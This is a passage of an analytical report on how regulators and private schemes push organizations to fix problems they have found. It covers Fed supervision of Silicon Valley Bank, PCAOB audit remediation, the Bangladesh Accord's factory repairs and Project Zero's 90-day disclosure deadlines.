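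By December 1, 2022, the supervision team had identified much of the problem. In a memo on how the bank would cope with a recession, the team noted that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, 12.5 percent of their total balances. The team warned that the bank could take large losses if further withdrawals forced it to sell its bonds. But the memo went to senior Fed staff and wasn't a finding, so it didn't require the bank to do anything.

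Better follow-up would therefore have solved only part of the problem. If the bank had fixed all six liquidity findings during 2022, it would have had a better emergency plan and a clearer idea of how quickly customers could withdraw their deposits, but it would still have had the same customers and probably most of the same bonds. The fixes might have been enough for the bank to survive, but nobody can tell from the list of findings.

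### Why escalation was slow

The Fed's supervisors considered a tougher rating in the autumn of 2021, soon after the liquidity examination. They decided they didn't yet have enough support for it, because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They postponed the ratings until they had examined the bank's governance, and downgraded the bank in August 2022.

The downgrade created a presumption that the Fed would take informal enforcement action, in this case through a memorandum of understanding. But the memorandum had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two divisions of the Fed's board in Washington, and California's regulator. It took longer still because officials wondered whether to add the results of upcoming examinations. Even if the bank had signed it, the memorandum would only have been an informal commitment.

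The review gives several reasons for this caution. The bank had grown so quickly that in February 2021 it moved into the programme for banks with over $100 billion in assets, and the Fed had no proper plan for the handover. The Fed had raised that threshold from $50 billion in 2018, which delayed closer supervision by at least three years. Staff also described pressure from policymakers after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding on its computer systems, but dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

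Fed staff told GAO that supervision had led the bank to replace its board chair, chief risk officer and treasurer. GAO still judged the San Francisco Fed's actions inadequate and said they "lacked urgency", American Banker reported.

### The missing trigger

GAO found that the Fed's instructions on escalation were too vague to prompt action. They listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number of open findings and their importance to the bank's safety, but didn't define how many findings were too many or which ones counted as important. The Fed had the power to compel Silicon Valley Bank to fix the problems, but its procedures set no deadline for using that power.

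Fed officials defended this approach to GAO, arguing that fixed criteria would limit examiners' judgement when new kinds of risk appeared. They have a point, because a simple count would treat a weak password policy and a weak plan for raising cash as equally serious. But a rule can require examiners to consider action without requiring them to take it. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a serious finding remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify any decision against one in writing to their managers. With a one-year cycle, a similar rule at the Fed would have required examiners to consider enforcement over Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings in about November 2022, which was late but while the bank was still open.

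The reluctance to escalate is an old problem. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither improved capital levels nor corrected the underlying causes. GAO noted that regulators preferred to work informally with banks. In testimony that March, GAO reported that banks were more likely to improve when regulators took the strongest actions available. Regulators hadn't chosen those cases at random, so the stronger actions may not explain all of the difference.

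The automatic rules on capital don't solve this, because capital often falls only after a bank has developed other problems. In 2011 GAO recommended adding triggers based on other warning signs. The regulators considered the idea but never adopted it, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). In March 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, which could cover interest-rate risk or poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

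GAO also recommended in March 2024 that the Fed make its escalation procedures clearer and include measurable criteria, so that it would act sooner. The Fed agreed, but 29 months later, on August 7, 2026, its staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures. GAO's page lists the recommendation as open.

GAO's November 2024 report also found that the Fed had no time limit for enforcement actions in complex cases, while the OCC aims to present an action to a bank within 180 days of starting the examination that prompted it. The Fed took about ten months to issue an informal action against another large institution that it had downgraded in June 2022. The FDIC had no central system for tracking its recommendations to banks, which made it harder to spot problems shared by several banks.

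### New limits on findings

Since late 2025, regulators have made it harder for examiners to issue findings. The Fed gave its staff new operating principles in October 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows an MRA or MRIA on safety-and-soundness grounds only for a problem that has significantly harmed a bank's finances or that, if left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to them. Examiners can raise lesser problems as "supervisory observations", which don't bind the bank.

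The OCC and FDIC adopted a similar test in a regulation that took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Their examiners may now issue an MRA only for an actual violation of a banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) also bars examiners from tracking whether a bank acts on an observation. They can't turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank keeps declining to act on it.

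Because of the change, the FDIC is also reviewing its outstanding findings and will either relabel them as MRAs or close them, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. The FDIC may therefore close some findings that banks haven't fixed, which would raise its closure rate without making any bank safer.

Regulators say they aim to concentrate on material financial risk, and they cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason. Bowman argues that supervision had become so unfocused that examiners and bank management overlooked or played down the interest-rate and liquidity risks that destroyed the bank. The list of findings gives her some support, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data, almost twice as many as concerned liquidity and interest rates.

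But the findings on liquidity and interest rates were mostly about plans, models and oversight, and such weaknesses can be hard to link to a future loss. The OCC and FDIC reply that their test is flexible enough. They note that poor emergency funding arrangements could qualify, and that in 2022 examiners could have treated a sharp rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable. That may be right, but it would have been harder for an examiner to establish at the time than it is to say now.

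Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, is the most prominent critic. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), he argues that bad management rarely shows up first as a shortage of capital or cash, so examiners who wait for evidence of financial harm will often act too late. He also objected to the Fed's plan to cut the staff of its supervision division by 30 percent by the end of 2026. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and thinks banks will probably save more than $100 million a year. It concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, but considers this unlikely.

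Under another Fed change, examiners should generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that a fix is complete, and should no longer test whether it lasts. If the fix fails later, they can issue a new finding. This avoids duplicate work and stops findings from staying open after the bank has fixed them. But internal reviews can miss half-finished repairs, as the IRS's reviews of its own closures did. Barr points out that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sometimes accepted their internal auditors' word, a practice its inspector general criticized in 2018.

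Under the new approach, Fed examiners can still do their own checks if they have judged a bank's internal audit ineffective. At Silicon Valley Bank, they didn't issue a Matter Requiring Immediate Attention on internal audit until May 2022. Before then, the new approach would have made them rely on auditors whose weaknesses they hadn't yet identified.

None of these changes creates the trigger that GAO asked for, and one removes a partial substitute for it. In November 2025 the Fed dropped the presumption that a large bank with significant deficiencies will face enforcement action. That presumption had prompted the draft memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank. The OCC and FDIC rule sets no deadline after which an unfixed MRA must lead to an enforcement action. Under the rule, failing to fix an MRA is also not enough by itself to count as an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds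 for an order.

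## Audit firms given twelve months before publication

US law on audit firms combines the secrecy of bank examinations with the publicity that the NTSB relies on. When inspectors criticize how a firm controls the quality of its work, the regulator keeps the criticism private for at least a year. It publishes the criticism only if the firm hasn't dealt with the problem in that time.

The regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress set up in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 US public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Six firms currently get annual inspections: the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), BDO and Grant Thornton.

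### From inspection to publication

Inspectors review parts of some of the firm's finished audits. They also examine its quality-control system, which includes staff training, supervision and the rules that keep auditors financially independent of their clients.

Part I of the inspection report covers individual audits and is public. Its most serious category, Part I.A, lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality-control system. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Act, reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), the Board can't publish these criticisms if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within a year of the report's date.

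During those twelve months the firm works on its corrective actions and sends the PCAOB evidence of them. According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), staff then consider whether each action is a real change, addresses the criticism, is well designed, was in operation by the deadline, and either works or seems likely to. They make a recommendation, and the Board rules on each criticism separately. A firm that fails has 30 days to ask the SEC to review the decision. Unless the SEC overturns it, the Board reissues the original report with the unresolved criticisms included. The PCAOB's public *Remediation* page lists the firms that failed.

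A firm can satisfy the Board without finishing the fix, but it must have made "reasonable progress". Work that could not have been completed within a year can count if the firm has a plan and has started on it. A firm can even pass after a later inspection finds the same kind of deficiency, if its efforts were strong enough. The Board therefore judges the quality of the response more than whether the problem is gone.

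The deadline applies only to the firm, not to the Board. In slides from the summer of 2026, PCAOB staff gave this example for a firm with annual inspections:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | End of the financial year covered by the audits |
| April to August 2025 | Inspection |
| March 31, 2026 | Date of the inspection report |
| March 31, 2027 | The firm's twelve months end |
| July to December 2027 | Proposed target for the Board's decision |

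The Board has taken between four months and three years to decide after the twelve months ended. Three years would move the decision in this example to March 2030, more than five years after the end of the audited financial year.

### How often firms fail

In 2024 the Board ruled on 101 inspection reports. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), firms satisfied the Board on every criticism in about 66 percent of the reports and failed on at least one in the rest. A firm that fixed nine criticisms out of ten would still count as a failure, so the share of individual criticisms fixed may well be higher than 66 percent.

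The 34 percent figure covers firms of all sizes. Most of the reports were probably about smaller firms, since few firms are large enough for annual inspections. Small firms vary widely in how seriously they take the process. The magazine CFO reported that in about 90 percent of cases from the 2007–2010 inspections, the firm discussed its problems with the PCAOB and took some corrective action. But the threat of publication has little effect on firms that don't mind being listed, and 20 firms didn't respond at all. "They just don't care," said Hanson, a PCAOB official, giving his personal view.

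Large firms have also missed the twelve-month deadline. The PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte in 2011 and later of PwC and Ernst & Young, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits*. Grant Thornton also missed the deadline, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB Dings Ernst & Young and Grant Thornton* describes, though it said it had since fixed the problems. The PCAOB has expanded two reports on BDO. At least five of the six firms now inspected annually have therefore missed the deadline at least once.

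The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* compares successful and unsuccessful fixes at 34 firms. Fixes were far more likely to be judged satisfactory when the criticism was new than when it was repeated. Several failures involved the engagement quality review, in which a reviewer outside the audit team checks the work before the firm issues its opinion. One firm responded to criticism of these reviews with a training course that only two of its seven reviewing partners attended. Firms did better when they hired an experienced reviewer or made a new checklist compulsory.

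Training alone was rarely enough for a complex or repeated problem. Hospital safety specialists also rank training among the weaker fixes, but the PCAOB analysis isn't independent evidence for that ranking. It partly reflects the criteria of PCAOB staff, who were already sceptical of training as an answer to repeated criticisms.

### Nine more pages on Deloitte

On October 17, 2011, the Board reissued a 2008 report on Deloitte with nine additional pages. It had never before published this part of a report on a large firm, according to CFO magazine. The pages drew on inspections at 18 of Deloitte's US offices between March and November 2007.

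The inspectors had found too many cases in which auditors relied only on the views of the client's own managers to support important parts of an audit. Auditors did too little to test companies' estimates and investment valuations. In some cases they lacked good evidence for managers' forecasts that contradicted the company's past results. The inspectors thought the problem might partly be "a firm culture that allows, or tolerates" this approach. Compliance Week reported that the inspectors also had concerns about supervision, training and how the firm's auditors consulted colleagues on difficult questions.

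Deloitte disputed the Board's conclusions, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*. Joe Echevarria, who had become chief executive that April, was more conciliatory. He said he had complete confidence in the firm's audits but agreed that the firm could improve.

The criticisms were almost four years old by the time investors could read them. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* cautioned that the decision covered only the twelve months after the original report and implied nothing about Deloitte's later efforts. An investor in 2011 therefore learned that the firm had responded inadequately by 2009, but not whether its audits were still weak.

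Deloitte apparently improved. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Identifies Audit Failures in Deloitte Inspection* quotes the firm's reply to the report on its 2010 inspection. In it, Deloitte promised to address the Board's observations on quality control and described investments in its practice. The Board later accepted its response to the criticisms from the 2009 and 2010 inspections, and Deloitte pointed out that inspectors were finding problems in fewer audits. But the rule keeps resolved criticisms private, so outsiders can't compare them with what the firm changed. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the publication, since Deloitte had a new chief executive and was already inspected every year.

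### Whether audits improved

The best evidence of improvement among small firms comes from a PCAOB report on 748 inspections of 578 US firms between 2007 and 2010. Inspectors reviewed parts of 1,801 audits, looking for deficiencies serious enough to leave the firm without sufficient evidence for its opinion. Among firms that had their second inspection in this period, 55 percent had at least one such deficiency the first time and 36 percent the second time.

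That is a drop of about a third, but there was no comparison group of uninspected firms, so some of the firms might have improved anyway. Inspectors also looked at different audits each time. It is unclear how much of any improvement came from the twelve-month rule rather than from being inspected or having Part I published.

For the Big Four, the usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees audit deficiencies level off at largest firms, but problems remain* gives the figures up to 2023, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives the later ones:

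| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The twelve-month rule was in force throughout, so it can't explain why the rate doubled and then fell. Inspectors choose many of the audits they review because of their risk, so the figures don't describe all of the firms' audits.

The drop in 2025 is suspiciously large. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. The blog post, on a site run by Columbia Law School, estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the overall Big Four improvement from 2024 to 2025 was random. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17 percent.

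Its author suspects that the Board or the SEC removed some of the staff's findings before publication. The four reports all had the same date the year before, but this time the dates ranged from May 21 to July 22, 2026, which might mean that some firms contested their findings. The author admits that this is speculation, and the firms may really have improved. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October PCAOB staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms. But the staff report comes from the same regulator, so it can't settle whether the regulator has become more lenient.

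### The argument over secrecy

The rule disadvantages investors, who may rely on an auditor for years without knowing that its regulator has found a serious weakness. If the firm satisfies the Board, investors will never find out. They also can't tell from Part I whether a report contains private criticisms.

Slow decisions make this worse. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Works to Reduce Remediation Backlog* describes an internal PCAOB review, which found that Board members worried that delays would make the information less useful to investors. In October 2013 the Board had yet to decide on 62 submissions from small firms, down from 89 a year earlier. Thirteen of the 62 came from inspections before 2010.

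Defenders of the rule can reply that the chance to keep criticisms private gives firms a reason to fix the problems. If the PCAOB published every criticism immediately, a firm would suffer much of the embarrassment whether or not it fixed the problem. Security researchers use a similar threat when they give software companies a deadline before disclosing a flaw. Privacy may also make firms more candid about what went wrong. In 2024 firms sent the PCAOB an average of two draft responses during the twelve months, and staff gave feedback on them. Firms do use the private period to consult the regulator, but they might also do so if the criticisms were public.

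These arguments justify the first twelve months better than they justify the wait that follows. After the twelve months, the firm can do little to change the result, so keeping the criticism private mainly gives the Board time to decide. The arguments also don't fully explain why a resolved criticism should stay private forever. The Board could publish it with the fix a few years later so that outsiders could check its judgement, but firms would then have less to gain from fixing the problem on time.

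Some clients can learn more than investors do, because firms may discuss their private findings with a client's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit. The blog post suggests that committees ask whether the final report omits any findings from the draft, and why.

### The Board's position in 2026

The twelve-month rule is still law, but Congress came close to abolishing the Board that applies it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has replaced all but one of the Board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. One law firm told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

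The Board is considering changes to its inspections with help from the Inspections Modernization Council, an outside advisory group it launched in May. In August, the Board posted the staff's discussion materials (PCAOB, 2026). Besides the four-to-nine-month target for decisions, staff suggested clearer guidance on what satisfies the Board and a severity rating for each finding. They are also looking at what more the Board could legally publish when a firm fails. The Board had not approved any of these ideas when it posted them.

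The current Board has already relaxed QC 1000, a standard for firms' quality-control systems that the previous Board adopted in 2024. In June it proposed dropping a requirement for an external quality-control function (Ho 2026, *PCAOB Proposes Rollbacks to Quality Control Standard Amid Audit Firm Pushback*), and in September it adopted amendments that ease the standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The standard takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). Inspectors will then judge quality control against different requirements, so later failure rates won't be directly comparable with the 34 percent rate from 2024.

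## Factory inspections in Bangladesh backed by a binding contract

On April 24, 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing at least 1,138 people. Five garment factories operated in the building, and private auditors had visited at least two of them.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had audited one of the five, Phantom Apparel, a few months earlier. This was a "social audit", which mainly examines how a factory treats its workers. After the disaster, TÜV said the audit system it used didn't cover fire and building safety, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). But *More for show than safety*, by the legal campaign group ECCHR, points out that the audit report described the building's construction quality as good and failed to mention child labour or forced overtime. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* says another audit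 company, Bureau Veritas, overlooked several obvious building violations at a second factory. Clothing brands that relied on these audits learned almost nothing about whether the building was safe.

### What the brands signed

In May 2013, 43 companies and ten labour organizations launched the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. By July 2015, 220 brands and retailers had joined. WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) describes the Accord's terms.

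The Accord was a legally binding contract between the brands and the unions, and factory owners weren't parties to it. Each brand had to disclose its Bangladeshi suppliers, get them to admit independent engineers, and require them to fix, by set dates, whatever the engineers found. The brand had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs. If a supplier wouldn't cooperate, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from all of that supplier's factories. If a brand didn't meet these obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration.

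Engineers gave each repair its own deadline. At P.M. Knittex, for example, they told the owner to reduce the weight on the floors immediately, to have an engineer check the buildings' stability within six weeks, and to finish any resulting work within six months (Bangladesh Accord's *P.M. Knittex (Pvt) Ltd* (2014)). The owner and the brands then wrote a corrective action plan, which the Accord published online after its chief safety inspector had approved it.

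Each item in a published plan was labeled "in progress" by default, "pending verification" once the factory reported a fix, and "corrected" once an Accord engineer had gone back and confirmed the fix. About 23 percent of the fixes that factories reported turned out to be missing or inadequate, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017).

Escalation had three stages: a notice from the Accord, a warning letter from the factory's customers, and an end to those customers' business with the factory. By April 2017 the Accord had started this process with 578 suppliers. Of these, 192 had met its demands, 315 were still in the first two stages, and 71 had lost their Accord customers.

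Publishing the plans also let outsiders put pressure on the brands. In January 2016 four campaign groups used them to show that all but one of H&M's "strategic suppliers" in Bangladesh were behind schedule, with nearly 1,000 renovations unfinished (International Labor Rights Forum, *Ongoing Safety Delays at H&M Suppliers in Bangladesh*, 2016). Outsiders can't check a bank's progress this way because bank examiners' findings are secret.

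### How much the factories repaired

A year after signing, the Accord was still inspecting factories for the first time. It finished inspecting the first 1,100 in September 2014. The table shows what happened next. The 2015 figures come from the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), and the 2016 and 2017 figures come from the following year's report. The 2018 figures come from Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, and the latest figures come from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026).

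| Date | Findings | Fixed, according to engineers | Fixed, counting factories' unchecked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2015 | 54,432 | 5% | 22% |
| November 30, 2015 | 95,293 | 21% | 50% |
| March 31, 2016 | 108,538 | 39% | 54% |
| April 1, 2017 | 126,560 | 64% | 74% |
| 2018 | 131,953 | 74% | – |
| June 30, 2026 | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |

The verified share almost doubled in the four months to March 2016, but the other column barely changed. The Accord was hiring dozens of engineers at the time and raising its target for follow-up inspections from 200 a month to 500. Much of the increase therefore came from checking repairs that factories had already reported.

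In 2018 the Accord's supporters usually quoted a progress rate of 85 percent, as IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord will continue until government is ready to take over* does. That rate included repairs that engineers had not checked, and the engineers had confirmed 74 percent. It also left out hazards that engineers found on later visits.

Even the verified figures somewhat overstate how much factories fixed, because the Accord counted only the findings in its current published plans. When a factory closed or lost its Accord customers, the Accord stopped counting its findings. By April 2017 this had happened to 278 factories, some of which had presumably fixed very little.

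Most factories also missed deadlines. In April 2017 the Accord classed 1,360 factories as behind schedule and 39 as on track, while 61 had finished all their initial repairs. This was a strict test, since a single overdue item put a factory behind schedule.

Repair rates varied widely by type of hazard. By April 2017 engineers had confirmed repairs for 76 percent of electrical findings, 61 percent of fire findings and 36 percent of structural ones. A factory can tighten a loose electrical connection in an afternoon. But if the first visit suggested that a building was weak, the owner had to hire an engineer for a detailed assessment, which took about 45 days. The Accord then usually needed four to six rounds of review before it let the strengthening work begin.

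By June 2026, factories had completed 74 percent of structural repairs and 69 percent of fire repairs, which had previously been ahead. Among fire repairs, completion was lowest for alarm systems (55 percent) and for sprinklers and other suppression systems (52 percent).

### Eight years to replace a fire alarm

Impress-Newtex Composite Textiles, a factory in Tangail, shows how an alarm could take so long. The RMG Sustainability Council (2023), which took over the Accord's inspections in 2020, recorded the history of each fire-safety item:

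| Date | Fire alarm at Impress-Newtex |
|---|---|
| June 24, 2014 | Engineers find the alarm system antiquated and allow nine months to install a new one |
| May 18, 2016 | The deadline in the factory's plan passes |
| December 13, 2018 | The new system is almost installed |
| November 7, 2019 | Neither the system nor its paperwork is ready for testing |
| October 11, 2020 | The system fails its test |
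| October 11, 2021 | Engineers finish another test and ask for a further check |
| February 13, 2022 | They ask for one more |
| May 16, 2022 | Engineers confirm that the system is fixed |

The factory reported in July 2019 that installation was complete, and this finding could have been closed then if its report had been enough. The system failed its test 15 months later.

The factory's structural repairs went faster. According to the structural inspection record from the RMG Sustainability Council (2023), the Accord accepted the factory's engineering assessment in October 2018. Engineers confirmed the last of the strengthening work in January 2019, three years after the deadline. By then the owner had also demolished the upper storey of one building.

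On repeat visits, engineers found problems that had come back. They found goods stored in the exit stairs in 2014, confirmed in November 2016 that the stairs were clear, and then found goods in exit stairs again in April 2017 and July 2018. In December 2018 they discovered that the factory was using a new four-storey building it hadn't submitted for assessment. In 2020 they found that the steel in the building's second-floor columns was 5 mm thinner than the drawings showed. According to a revised assessment, the building didn't need strengthening.

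### The unions' cases against two brands

IndustriALL and UNI, the two global unions that had signed the Accord, used its arbitration clause twice, bringing cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers meet repair deadlines and had not negotiated terms that would let suppliers pay for the work (IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win*).

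In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2017). The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018 and paid more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs, according to IndustriALL (2018), so the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the contract.

The cases showed that the unions could make a brand pay, but it took them well over a year. The arbitrators also kept confidential the names of the brands the unions had accused of letting repairs fall behind, even though anyone could look up a factory's overdue fire doors.

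### The handover to the RMG Sustainability Council

The first Accord ran for five years, and more than 190 brands signed a successor in 2018. By then, the Accord's future in Bangladesh was in dispute. It eventually agreed with the factory owners' association to leave after a 281-day transition, Just Style reported. On June 1, 2020, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over its Bangladeshi staff and operations. Factory owners, brands and unions share control of the council.

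The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, pointed out that the council can't legally force brands to stop buying from a factory that makes no progress. Brands still have a binding contract with the unions, now called the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, which 248 had joined by September 2026. But the engineers now work for the council, while the contract used to enforce their findings belongs to a separate organization.

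The Accord and the council have not worked together smoothly. At a meeting of the Accord's steering committee in September 2025, a brand representative argued that the two organizations had no legal relationship. The Accord's staff replied that the organizations had a cooperation and financing agreement. The council's board had not met in person since before the summer of 2024 (International Accord's *Steering Committee Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025)).

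It is hard to tell whether the handover slowed repairs. Engineers had confirmed 74 percent of repairs by 2018 and 81 percent by 2026, a small gain for eight years. But new factories kept joining and inspectors kept finding new hazards, so the list of repairs grew by more than 24,000 in that time.

The RMG Sustainability Council's progress rate was 91 percent in April 2023 (*Safety Remediation Progress*, 2023). In January 2026 the council began publishing a stricter measure, in reports that cover all findings and give the verified share first.

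In June 2026 there was a backlog of roughly 11,000 findings that factories had reported as fixed but engineers had not yet confirmed. If these fixes fail as often as reported fixes did in 2017, about 2,500 of the findings are still not fixed. Union representatives at the 2025 meeting wanted to spend surplus funds on more follow-up inspections. Factory owners had also complained about the delays, but thought the council already had enough engineers. The committee agreed in principle to halve the fees that brands pay for the Bangladesh programme, and asked for a budget that would still fund more follow-up inspections.

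Boiler repairs, a later addition to the programme, are furthest behind. By June 2026 engineers had confirmed repairs for only 13 percent of the 23,871 boiler findings. But they had confirmed repairs to 51 percent of the 641 boilers with critical findings, and the other 49 percent were out of use, temporarily or permanently. Shutting down a boiler protects workers until it is repaired and gives the owner a reason to repair it quickly.

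### Cost, control and coverage

Factory owners complained about the cost. The contract required brands to make repairs affordable but not to pay for them, and buyers were already pressing factories on price. In 2018 the president of the factory owners' association described "a lot of pain" in the repair process, but said the industry would have struggled to make the same progress without the Accord.

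Some suppliers received help with costs. One says that the Accord covered 75 percent of the cost of its fire system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. This testimonial appears on the Accord's own website, in *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, so it may not be typical. According to the International Accord, brands also spent more than $70 million on the programme itself over the first ten years, which is different from paying for safety equipment such as sprinklers.

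Another objection was that foreign companies and unions should not decide which Bangladeshi factories stay in business. Eight Bangladeshi unions signed the original contract, but the factory owners and the government had no vote in it. The best reply to this objection is that the government wasn't enforcing safety rules itself, as Rana Plaza had shown. The handover addressed the objection by giving owners a share of control, but it also separated the inspectors from the penalty.

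The programme also missed many workers. NYU Stern (2017) calculated that the Accord and a parallel programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, together covered 3.2 million of the 5.1 million workers in export garment factories, or about 63 percent. This limit is hard to avoid because a contract among buyers gives them no leverage over factories that sell to someone else. For the same reason, a factory that lost its Accord customers could keep operating in the same unsafe building if it found other buyers.

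### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

Walmart, Gap, Target and other mostly North American retailers stayed out of the Accord and formed the Alliance in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, required repairs and cut off suppliers that refused. But unions were not parties to the Alliance agreement, so they could not take a retailer to arbitration under it.

The Alliance claimed that its factories had completed almost 90 percent of their repairs by 2018, according to Upstream Journal's *Worker rights*. If so, the Alliance did at least as well as the Accord without giving unions the power to enforce the agreement. The threat of losing customers, which both programmes used, may have mattered more than the threat of arbitration.

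The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the 90 percent is the Alliance's own figure and the programmes overlapped. By late 2015 the Alliance had inspected 274 factories that also supplied Accord brands, and the Accord was monitoring the repairs there, so some of the Alliance's success may be due to the Accord.

The Alliance ended in 2018, as planned, and its members intended to pass their responsibilities to a separate monitoring body. Five years is a short time for this kind of work, and Impress-Newtex's new fire alarm had not yet been tested when the Alliance ended.

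## Software flaws, disclosure deadlines and the repair backlog

Someone who finds a security flaw in another organization's software can publish it, but they usually can't order a repair and have no contract like the one in Bangladesh. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software), gives the vendor time to fix it, and then makes it public. Government institutes have also reported flaws in AI products privately to the developers.

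Software vendors originally decided how long they needed to fix a reported flaw, and Google's security researchers worked that way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, now sets the deadline itself.

### Ninety days

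A vendor has 90 days from Project Zero's report to release a fix. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes on day 90, though a vendor can get a 14-day extension if it commits to releasing a fix in that time. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes it with an assessment of the vendor's reply.

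The PCAOB makes a similar threat to audit firms, but it has taken up to three years after its deadline to decide whether to publish. Project Zero has made exceptions to its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that stayed private for 216 days.

Vendors usually meet the deadline. The table compares Google Project Zero's long-run figures, from July 2025, with its 2026 reports whose 90-day deadlines had passed by November 3, 2026. The second column is a tally from *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of recent reports.

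| | February 2015 to July 2025 | 2026 reports due by November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,927 | 46 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 (85%) | 37 (80%) |
| Fixed in the next 14 days | 238 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Not fixed in that time | 60 (3%) | 6 (13%) |

Project Zero reports a long-run fix rate of 96.9 percent, which combines the first two rows of fixes. The rate counts only reports marked "new" or "fixed", so it appears to leave out flaws that vendors refused to fix. The 2026 sample is small, and one of the six unfixed flaws was only two days overdue. The other five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and three of those dated from March.

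It is less clear how much of this success comes from the deadline. Project Zero credits it with a 40 percent faster response from one vendor over seven years, and says another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. But its reports are also unusually easy to act on. The researchers describe each flaw in detail, often suggest a repair, and help check the vendor's patch, which has sometimes been incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Project Zero also understands that some vendors handle its reports ahead of others that come without a deadline, so part of the gain may come at the expense of other repairs.

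The main objection to the rule is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it normally publishes only one of the several flaws a real attack usually requires. Attackers skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find their own flaws, and the vendor's fix usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. This defence is reasonable for the 60 unfixed flaws that Project Zero published in ten years, but it would be much weaker if vendors were missing thousands of deadlines.

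In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the change is meant to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the delay between a supplier's fix and its inclusion in the products that rely on it. For example, a graphics chip maker may fix its driver, while phone manufacturers take months to include the new driver in their own updates. Manufacturers who see the announcement know that a fix is probably coming.

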